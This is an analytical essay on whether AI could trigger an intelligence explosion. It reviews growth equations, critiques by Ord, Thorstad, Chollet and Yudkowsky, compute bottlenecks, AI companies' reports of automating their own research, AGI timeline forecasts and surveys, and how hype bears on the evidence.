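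| 2 | 50% shorter | just under 4 years | 4 years |

Existing measurements of AI progress are far too rough to distinguish an r of 0.9, at which growth keeps slowing, from an r of 1.1, at which it becomes infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. People who use the equation generally expect it to stop fitting at some point, but perhaps only after capability has grown by many powers of ten.

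### How diminishing returns enter the equation

Research in most fields gets harder as it goes on, but Good took it for granted that better designers would keep producing better designs. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad also cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, so chipmakers needed about 18 times as much research effort to keep Moore's law going.

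The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in 1995 that allows for this:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is above zero and makes ideas harder to find as A rises, so with a fixed number of researchers, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

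AI changes this because the researchers can be AI systems. If A measures how efficiently these systems use compute, a fixed stock of computers can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A. Replacing L with A gives the first equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic when λ is larger than β, meaning that the growing workforce more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find.

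Bloom's figure gives a rough estimate of β for chips. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, a factor of some three million, at a fairly steady rate. For the rate to stay steady, 18^λ must equal 3,000,000^β, which makes β about a fifth of λ and puts r well above 1. Research did get harder, but much more slowly than chips improved. The eighteenfold figure is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion in this model, although people often quote it as evidence against one.

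The calculation generously assumes that AI systems can do all the work of chip researchers, that their number grows in proportion to the power of the chips, and that factories cause no delays.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine learning, worked out a simple case of runaway growth in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles every 24 months, and that AI systems take over the research behind it. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 12 months. The ones after that take 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, and so on. These times add up to 48 months, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years.

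Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because engineers need at least that long to build and test a new chip. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months. By month 48 there have been only five, and computers are 32 times faster instead of infinitely faster. From then on, speed doubles every three months and so grows sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but still exponential growth.

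Ord's main result in 2026 generalises this example. He defines the *generation time* as the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, from one AI system to its improved successor. Continuous equations such as dA/dt = kA^r ignore it, because they treat every tiny improvement as if it took effect at once. Ord works in separate steps instead and proves that a singularity requires two things:

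- The generation times must shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time.
- Capability must grow without limit as the generations go by.

The size of each improvement hardly matters to whether a singularity occurs. If every generation takes half as long as the last, a singularity follows even if each one adds the same fixed amount, but if the generation time can't fall below some minimum above zero, there is no singularity however large the improvements are.

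Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation takes a year and increases capability by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. It doubles almost eleven times in the fifth year alone but remains finite at every date. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year.

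Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving a model's training method takes months. A model can rewrite its own scaffolding, the software that feeds it instructions and tools, in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI systems replaced slow human researchers, settle into a faster exponential at machine speed, and eventually level off.

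This makes a mathematical singularity improbable, but premise 4 doesn't need one. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Ord is more doubtful about what that progress would consist of. The A in these models usually measures efficiency, so the explosion would be in the amount of AI labour. Even with unlimited compute, today's methods might not produce systems that excel at work nobody can score automatically.

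### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting the singularity hypothesis, including his slow-returns argument, which includes the comparison of transistor counts, and the argument that research gets harder. He starts with the burden of proof. In a model that Bostrom uses, an AI system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad says that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, and that showing fast growth is possible, or even that it has begun, isn't enough.

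Accelerating growth does not always continue, as world population shows. It grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated that it would become infinite in 2026 if the pattern continued. The population is now a little over eight billion, and the United Nations expects it to level off at around eleven billion.

His other two reasons are bottlenecks and physical constraints. Even if nine-tenths of a process took no time at all, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Improving AI also requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times faster overnight.

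Thorstad then argues that the best-known philosophical defences don't meet the burden. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person draws on the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. It also confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right.

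Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is less successful. Bostrom calculates a system's rate of improvement by dividing the effort that goes into improving it by its *recalcitrance*, the effort needed for one unit of improvement. He gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as the system improves, and cites Moore's law as support. Thorstad answers with Bloom's finding that doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to need 18 times the effort, and concludes that recalcitrance rose. But the last doubling before 2014 added over a million times as many transistors as the first one after 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell nearly as fast as Bostrom's model requires. Thorstad can still argue that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, but that depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

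So hyperbolic growth can survive diminishing returns. Thorstad doesn't need to deny this, because he presents diminishing returns as a reason for doubt, not as proof of impossibility. The equation that gives r = 1 + λ − β leaves out bottlenecks, which are the bigger problem for his opponents.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on self-improving systems

François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and bottlenecks were central to his argument. Yudkowsky replied almost paragraph by paragraph in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

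Chollet points out that self-improving systems are common. Better manufacturing robots help to make better robots, and a larger empire has more soldiers to expand with. None of these systems grows explosively, because other parts of the system hold it back and opponents react. Science improves its own tools too, but he thinks physicists made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. He adds that no individual could design an AI system without the books, computers and institutions of a whole civilisation, and neither could a single machine slightly cleverer than a person.

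Yudkowsky replies that the world economy contains plenty of bottlenecks and has grown exponentially anyway, because people find ways round them. He answers the point about the power of civilisation with the example of DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over many centuries after playing against itself for three days. He also objects to inferring a limit from the most brilliant humans, who all have brains of roughly the same size and design, just as the cleverest chimpanzee would be a poor guide to whether anyone could walk on the Moon.

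The example of the economy refutes Chollet's claim that such systems improve only linearly, but it is weaker support for an intelligence explosion, since the world economy grows by only a few per cent a year. AlphaGo Zero is impressive, but it had the unusual advantage that it could play millions of games inside a computer and use the rules of Go to determine who had won. An AI system trying to design a better one usually has to train a model to test an idea. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear and blames human bureaucracy, which he wouldn't expect to hamper a single unified mind. He may be right, but he offers no evidence.

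Their disagreement narrows when Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have ordinary computers to experiment on. Chollet had written that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky finds this claim startling, and guesses that progress might be 50 times faster rather than a thousand, because the researchers would have to make do with smaller and quicker experiments. How much of the speed-up would be lost is an empirical question.

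### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how much limited compute would constrain an explosion driven by software alone, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms while the supply of chips stays fixed. Research then needs two inputs, cognitive labour and compute for experiments, and the key quantity is the *elasticity of substitution* between them, σ. Economists estimate it from how firms react to prices. It is the percentage by which firms increase their compute per worker when the price of labour relative to compute rises by 1 per cent.

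When σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a lack of experiments, so a software explosion needs only the condition given earlier, that r is above 1. When σ is below 1, extra thinking soon achieves very little. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the two inputs are equally important at the start, an unlimited supply of AI researchers can at most double the effective research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research goes on, so quickly that even a fixed number of human researchers could cause one. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

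The researchers got two answers from figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

| What counts as the second input | Estimate of σ | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | thinking can replace compute |
| Number of near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | thinking cannot replace experiments |

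Both answers come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But frontier models also became much larger. If an idea needs testing on a model of nearly that size, the price of each experiment rose faster than salaries, and the companies kept paying it. That suggests they couldn't do without the experiments. (A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

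The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, the ratio a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which makes the second estimate especially unreliable. Which estimate is right probably depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. Many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, which favours the pessimistic estimate, but AI researchers might get better at designing small experiments whose results carry over.

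### Fast growth without a feedback loop

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that progress could be very rapid even if AI doesn't improve itself. They define *AI research effort* as the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to match the contribution of all the world's AI systems. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, because the efficiency of running a model of a given ability rises about tenfold and the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold.

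The consequences are easy to miss while AI's share of research effort is small. Suppose that human effort is 100 units and grows by 4 per cent a year, while AI effort is 1 unit and grows 25-fold a year. The total rises by 28 per cent in the first year, almost sixfold in the second and more than twentyfold in the third. Growth in the total speeds up because AI effort becomes the larger part of it, even though AI effort grows at the same rate throughout.

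MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect the 25-fold rate to last. In their moderate scenario, developers increase both training compute and the compute for running models 10,000-fold over a decade, and algorithms become 1,000 times more efficient. AI research effort then grows by a factor of 10^11, or about twelvefold a year. They think there is a roughly even chance that AI systems would speed up progress in their own software, in which case they expect research effort to grow by a factor of around 10^16.

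These numbers are uncertain. The tenfold fall in cost is based largely on the price of reaching one score on one multiple-choice test. The calculation also counts each copy of a model as another researcher, though a million copies may have to share the same few laboratories or chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics. Most importantly, the argument applies only once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, including the work that requires judgement, which they still seem to lack.

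However, its conclusion can hold even if the growth rate is far off. Suppose that making research ten times faster takes a hundred times the effort. Once AI effort equals today's human effort, it would grow a hundredfold in under two years at twelvefold annual growth, or in a little over four years at threefold growth. This argument seems to support premise 4 better than Good's feedback does, because it doesn't depend on a particular value of r. But it assumes that compute keeps growing, so a slowdown around 2029 would weaken it.

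### What the AI companies report

AI systems already do some AI research. In 2025 Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent, according to Whitfill and Wu. Since then AI companies have published much larger numbers about their own work, and outsiders can check few of them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement (RSI) by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by 2026, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview of Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. It also reports that each employee produced eight times as much code as before.

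If programming takes up half of a researcher's working day, producing eight times as much code per hour makes the whole job only about 1.8 times faster. The extra code may also be less valuable than the code people used to write by hand. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration of research.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, so neither the trend nor the absolute figures are independent evidence, though the trend is more informative.

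Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces OpenAI's chart of its median researcher's daily spending on AI. Spending was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that it began rising steeply in late July when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries. OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal and measured the result itself, and people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

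The best outside evidence is a pair of case studies that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and newer models have come out since, but both cases fit METR's finding that models did badly when asked to design useful evaluations.

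El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that there had been "exactly zero instances" of sustained self-improvement, and that people had made every major breakthrough in AI design. He also argued that returns were falling, because annual gains on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, had dropped from 16.1 points to 3.6 while spending rose. This second argument is weak, since gains on any test must shrink as scores approach 100 per cent. His main claim has held up better. The companies' figures show AI doing more and more of the work, but nobody has shown a process that keeps accelerating without more chips or people.

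### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if the supply of human labour and training compute stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration* and avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from slight feedback to full automation.

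The model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms make further improvements harder to find, but they also make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find improvements faster. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the second effect outweighs the first.

They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to estimate whether the feedback can sustain itself. For that to happen, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From what companies have reported about how much AI helps their engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since programming agents appeared. Over a year's progress of 15 points, that multiplies research productivity by about 3.6, when about 8 is needed. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

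The estimate depends on the companies' own reports and on the assumption that help with engineering counts as help with research. In a note published by METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gain per point also seems to have been rising, so an average over the whole period may already be too low.

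On the other hand, some of the present gains may be temporary. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the harvest speeds up until those branches are bare, and then depends on people with ladders again. Newer models may be able to find harder improvements, but fast early progress wouldn't show how many of the possible improvements they can find.

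Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI systems could become much better at a narrow task, such as making training more efficient, without improving as much at other work. The feedback would then produce large efficiency gains, but not necessarily superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Better data would help, but measurements of present growth cannot settle whether growth will run away. According to Ord, that depends on how the feedback behaves over its entire future, so a strong return this year is only limited evidence. Cunningham's team would like companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Ord suggests that governments could also require companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

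## What forecasters conclude and how earlier forecasts turned out

Companies publish little of this information, so forecasters must combine trends in compute, software and capability with much guesswork to estimate a date. Forecasts made in 2026 put human-level AI anywhere from the early 2030s to 2050. Most are for AGI, and few people have given a date for superintelligence.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

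The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By publication, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), they expected a superhuman AI programmer to arrive about a year and a half later than in the story.

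The group's newer model, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, has three stages:

1. AI systems take over programming. This stage ends with an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire programming staff.
2. AI systems acquire research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, until they match the best human researcher.
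3. AI systems do all the research and improve their successors until they reach superintelligence or progress peters out.

The group defines superintelligence as a system that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional. This definition is close to Bostrom's, but it requires a scale for measuring the two gaps.

Measured trends mainly inform the first stage. In summer 2026 the AI Futures Project began using three methods to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. The first extrapolates METR's time horizons to the length of task that such a system would have to handle. The second extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The third, which the project weights most heavily, extrapolates how much AI speeds up human programmers.

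Kokotajlo's simplest version of the third method starts from a speed-up of 2, meaning that programmers get twice as much done with AI, a gain of 1 over working without it. He assumes that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

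Nobody knows the starting speed-up well. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, which would cut the wait to 13 months. A study by METR found a speed-up as low as 1.04 times, which would lengthen the wait to 44 months. METR thinks its result is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

A reader of the update raised the more basic objection that speeding up human programmers is no evidence that AI can work without them. If AI did 95 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, programming would go 20 times faster, but a company that laid off its programmers would finish nothing. The group's full model assumes that AI will eventually master every programming task, which is plausible, but the speed-up trend can't confirm it.

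The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The summer update brought the forecasts slightly closer. A third author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's 70 per cent chance by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder, and 60 per cent within three years. All the group's forecasts now assume that developers go as fast as they technically can, so a pause or strict regulation would make the real dates later.

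The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This seems a weak reason, because the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgement and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The methods also depend on the same AI models continuing to improve, so a slowdown would make all three wrong.

Changes to forecasting models have shifted predictions as much as new evidence has. The model behind *AI 2027* left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug made it overestimate how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate programming. Fixing these errors, along with other changes, made the median date for full automation of programming three to five years later.

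### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Other organisations collect forecasts from many people instead of building a model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey by AI Impacts, which has polled published AI researchers since 2016. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a small survey by the news site Cybernews. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts.

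| Organisation | Respondents | Date of answers | Event | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | panel of experts | April to May 2026 | most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | superforecasters | April to May 2026 | the same | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| AI Impacts | 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
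| AI Impacts | the same | December 2024 | machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Cybernews | 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | AGI exists | within 3 to 5 years |
| Metaculus | about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 |

(The Cybernews entry is the answer at which the running total passes half.)

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defines it as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Cybernews's definition required only that a system handle a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a trained person, and 22 per cent of its respondents thought one already existed. Metaculus's criteria include the ability to put together a model car.

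The institute's dates also leave out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, which the median expert put at 20 per cent. If it did arrive, they gave a 50 per cent chance of it coming by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Combining these figures moves the date when AGI becomes more likely than not to the late 2050s.

The two dates from AI Impacts' survey are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts doesn't know why. The gap is hard to reconcile, because a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. The results were published in September 2026, but researchers answered before AI agents became widely useful. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and staff of the leading companies were probably underrepresented.

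The trend within this series is more informative because AI Impacts has kept asking similar questions. The forecast date for every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest. The date for every occupation has also moved closer since the 2023 survey, for which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a date of 2116.

Metaculus forecasts have shifted much faster. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Ord, includes a chart on which the expected wait for AGI falls from about 50 years to about five within five years. The wait then grew again, as the forecast date moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. 80,000 Hours explains that the first reasoning models had raised hopes that skill at mathematics and programming would carry over to messier work, such as organising an event. This mostly didn't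 happen, and the high cost of longer thinking became clear. In early 2026, better programming agents led many experts to expect faster progress again.

Only a few surveys have asked about superintelligence itself. Respondents to the survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than thirty years later. In the Cybernews survey, 6 per cent thought superintelligence already existed, 21 per cent expected it in six to ten years, and 13 per cent thought it would take more than 25. The Cybernews figures are very rough because the survey had only 103 respondents.

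The heads of AI companies are far more optimistic than most forecasters. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of such predictions. It also found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, which people leave out when they quote a single date.

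### Are present methods enough?

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Since then METR's time horizons have grown from about an hour to about a working week. Whether that counts against the majority depends on what "scaling up current approaches" means. If it means making the language models of 2024 larger, the disappointment over GPT-4.5 suggests the majority may have been right. If it means training neural networks with ever more compute and data, it has taken developers much further than many sceptics expected, though they haven't reached AGI by the stricter definitions.

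Opinion may have shifted a little, but the questions and samples differ too much for a direct comparison. In the Cybernews survey, 52 per cent of respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19 per cent said that present methods are enough and 26 per cent said that they might be. In the same survey, 66 per cent thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18 per cent must hold this view while also saying that a breakthrough is needed.

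### Ord's list of errors

In a July 2026 interview, Ord listed fourteen mistakes people make about AGI timelines. Several concern the evidence. People treat AI research as just programming or just a series of small improvements. They assume that the current benchmark is the last one, that different abilities will arrive together, and that a model is as capable as it sounds. Other mistakes concern the use of forecasts. People confuse what could happen with what will, compare dates for different events that share a name, ignore experts who disagree, and remember the median but forget the range. When planning, some people treat uncertainty as permission to carry on as before, and others choose the plan they would least regret instead of the one likely to do most good.

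One of the most important mistakes is to extrapolate a trend without knowing what level it has to reach. Even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI. Kokotajlo has the same worry, and asked in 2025 whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month or a hundred years. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it would grow from one month to a hundred years in only about three and a half years. But that calculation assumes that some horizon on METR's scale is enough. Ord's deeper concern is that AI may saturate the scale and still lack an ability that nobody has measured, and perhaps lack another once it gains that one.

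In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier. The change may well have been reasonable, but it shows how much the required horizon depends on judgement.

Another mistake is to assume that inputs will keep growing at the same rate. Growth in compute may slow around 2029, which is a strong objection to forecasts that extend a straight line. The objection applies less to the AI Futures Project, whose model already includes slower growth in compute. 80,000 Hours expects progress to slow if AGI hasn't arrived by about 2032.

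Ord also distinguishes intelligence from capability. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, who would still need experience, contacts and other people's trust before running a large company. Acquiring these might take six months to twenty years, depending on the job. This would delay superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since Bostrom defines it by performance.

Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from about three years away to more than a hundred. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that has at least doubled the pace of science. A range that wide is hard to prove wrong, but it may fairly summarise what people know.

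### Forecasters who expected too little

The best-documented errors since 2020 are underestimates of benchmark progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* assesses forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, using the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but both did badly on AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

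AI progress has continued to outpace expert panels' forecasts. In the spring of 2026 the best 80 per cent time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the institute's median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same experts thought there was an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. GPT-6 Astra has a 50 per cent horizon of a working week. If its success rate falls with task length about as fast as Mythos Preview's did, its 80 per cent horizon is roughly eight hours, and the 2030 milestone may have been reached in 2026.

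Well-known sceptics have a more mixed record. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. His complaint that deep learning systems are unreliable has held up much better than the claim in his title. In early 2024 he predicted that the year would bring several models about as good as GPT-4, price wars and no lasting fix for hallucinations, and he was largely right.

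In 2022 Marcus also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would still fail at least three of five tasks in 2029. The tasks were following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Models have made great progress on at least the last two, but it is too early to say who would win.

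In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a long list of predictions with dates attached, which he grades every January. He was right to expect self-driving cars to spread much more slowly than their makers promised. His predictions about deep learning were less accurate. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that its era was over. He also expected people to agree on the next big thing "beyond deep learning" between 2023 and 2027. He later counted language models as fulfilling this prediction, and the timing fits, but they are a form of deep learning. His prediction that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048 remains open.

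### Forecasters who expected too much

People who expected rapid progress have missed dates as well. In 2020 Musk said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. More than a year later, by Anthropic's own count, Claude was writing about 80 per cent of the company's code. Amodei was right about the direction but too early, even for a company with strong reasons to use its own product.

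*AI 2027* has been more accurate than either of these, though it also predicted faster progress than has occurred. Its authors compare the rate at which various measures have changed with the rate in the story. In April 2026 they put the real pace at about 65 per cent of the predicted one, and in the summer at 70 to 90 per cent. Part of the apparent improvement may be because the later comparison leaves out some older predictions about benchmarks and compute.

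The story was close on the automation of programming in early 2026 and on how far Chinese developers would trail the leaders, predicting six months when the actual gap was about seven. It also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of the year, which doesn't seem to have happened. It overestimated how much the public would care about AI, at least on the survey question it used.

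At 75 per cent of the predicted pace, the world in November 2026 has reached about June 2026 in the story. Automated research and the intelligence explosion come later, so the forecast's good record so far doesn't test the part that leads to superintelligence.

### What a good record on benchmarks is worth

A forecaster who predicted benchmark scores correctly deserves more trust about next year's scores, but not necessarily about longer-term forecasts. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it does not yet know how accuracy over two or three years relates to accuracy over five to eight. Nobody has a long record of predicting superintelligence, and the results of old forecasts based on the brain's computing power mostly show how well people predicted hardware progress.

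Experts underestimated how soon AI would pass benchmarks. That is a good reason to move their benchmark forecasts earlier, but a weaker reason to move their AGI forecasts by the same amount. An expert who misjudged when AI would pass a test could still be right that passing it would change little. Kokotajlo's group could also be right about the tests but too optimistic about what follows. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict, but useful only as fast as pessimists predict.

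Suppose someone accepts Halstead's 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and Lifland's 60 per cent chance that superintelligence follows within three years. If the second figure is the same whenever the coder arrives, the chance of superintelligence by January 2033 is at least 36 per cent. Better evidence about programming might raise the first figure to 90 per cent, but the minimum would then be only 54 per cent unless the second figure rose too.

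The second figure depends largely on research taste, for which there is much less data. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in research taste. That would be more relevant than another programming record, but P-Zero tested taste only on problems with checkable answers.

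## Hype and what it does to the evidence

With so little data on research taste, many people rely on what the heads of AI companies say about how close they are. Critics call much of this hype, by which they may mean that the claims go beyond the evidence, that the people making them may profit when others believe them, or that people believe them for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as a wish to escape death. Each complaint can be true without the others. For example, a salesman who profits from a claim about his product may still be describing it accurately.

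An exaggerated claim is faulty, but it can be corrected by keeping only the part that the evidence supports. Working out what follows from a profit motive or wishful thinking takes more care, because these are facts about the people making the claim.

### The Navy's perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a learning program by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After about fifty attempts, it had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Navy hoped to build a version in about a year, at a cost of $100,000, that could read and write.

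The demonstration supported a much smaller claim, that a machine could learn a simple distinction from examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections cannot learn some very simple patterns, such as whether exactly one of two switches is on. Funding for neural network research then dwindled.

The 1958 newspaper stories about the Navy's machine were poor evidence for or against neural networks. Someone who dismissed neural networks because of those stories would have been right about the machine but wrong about the idea behind it, since today's language models, which can talk, write and interpret pictures, are neural networks with many layers.

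### Where a belief comes from

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are not evidence about molecules, but chemists tested the idea and found that benzene is a ring. Likewise, showing that Kurzweil expects the singularity because he fears death would explain his belief but would not be evidence against it.

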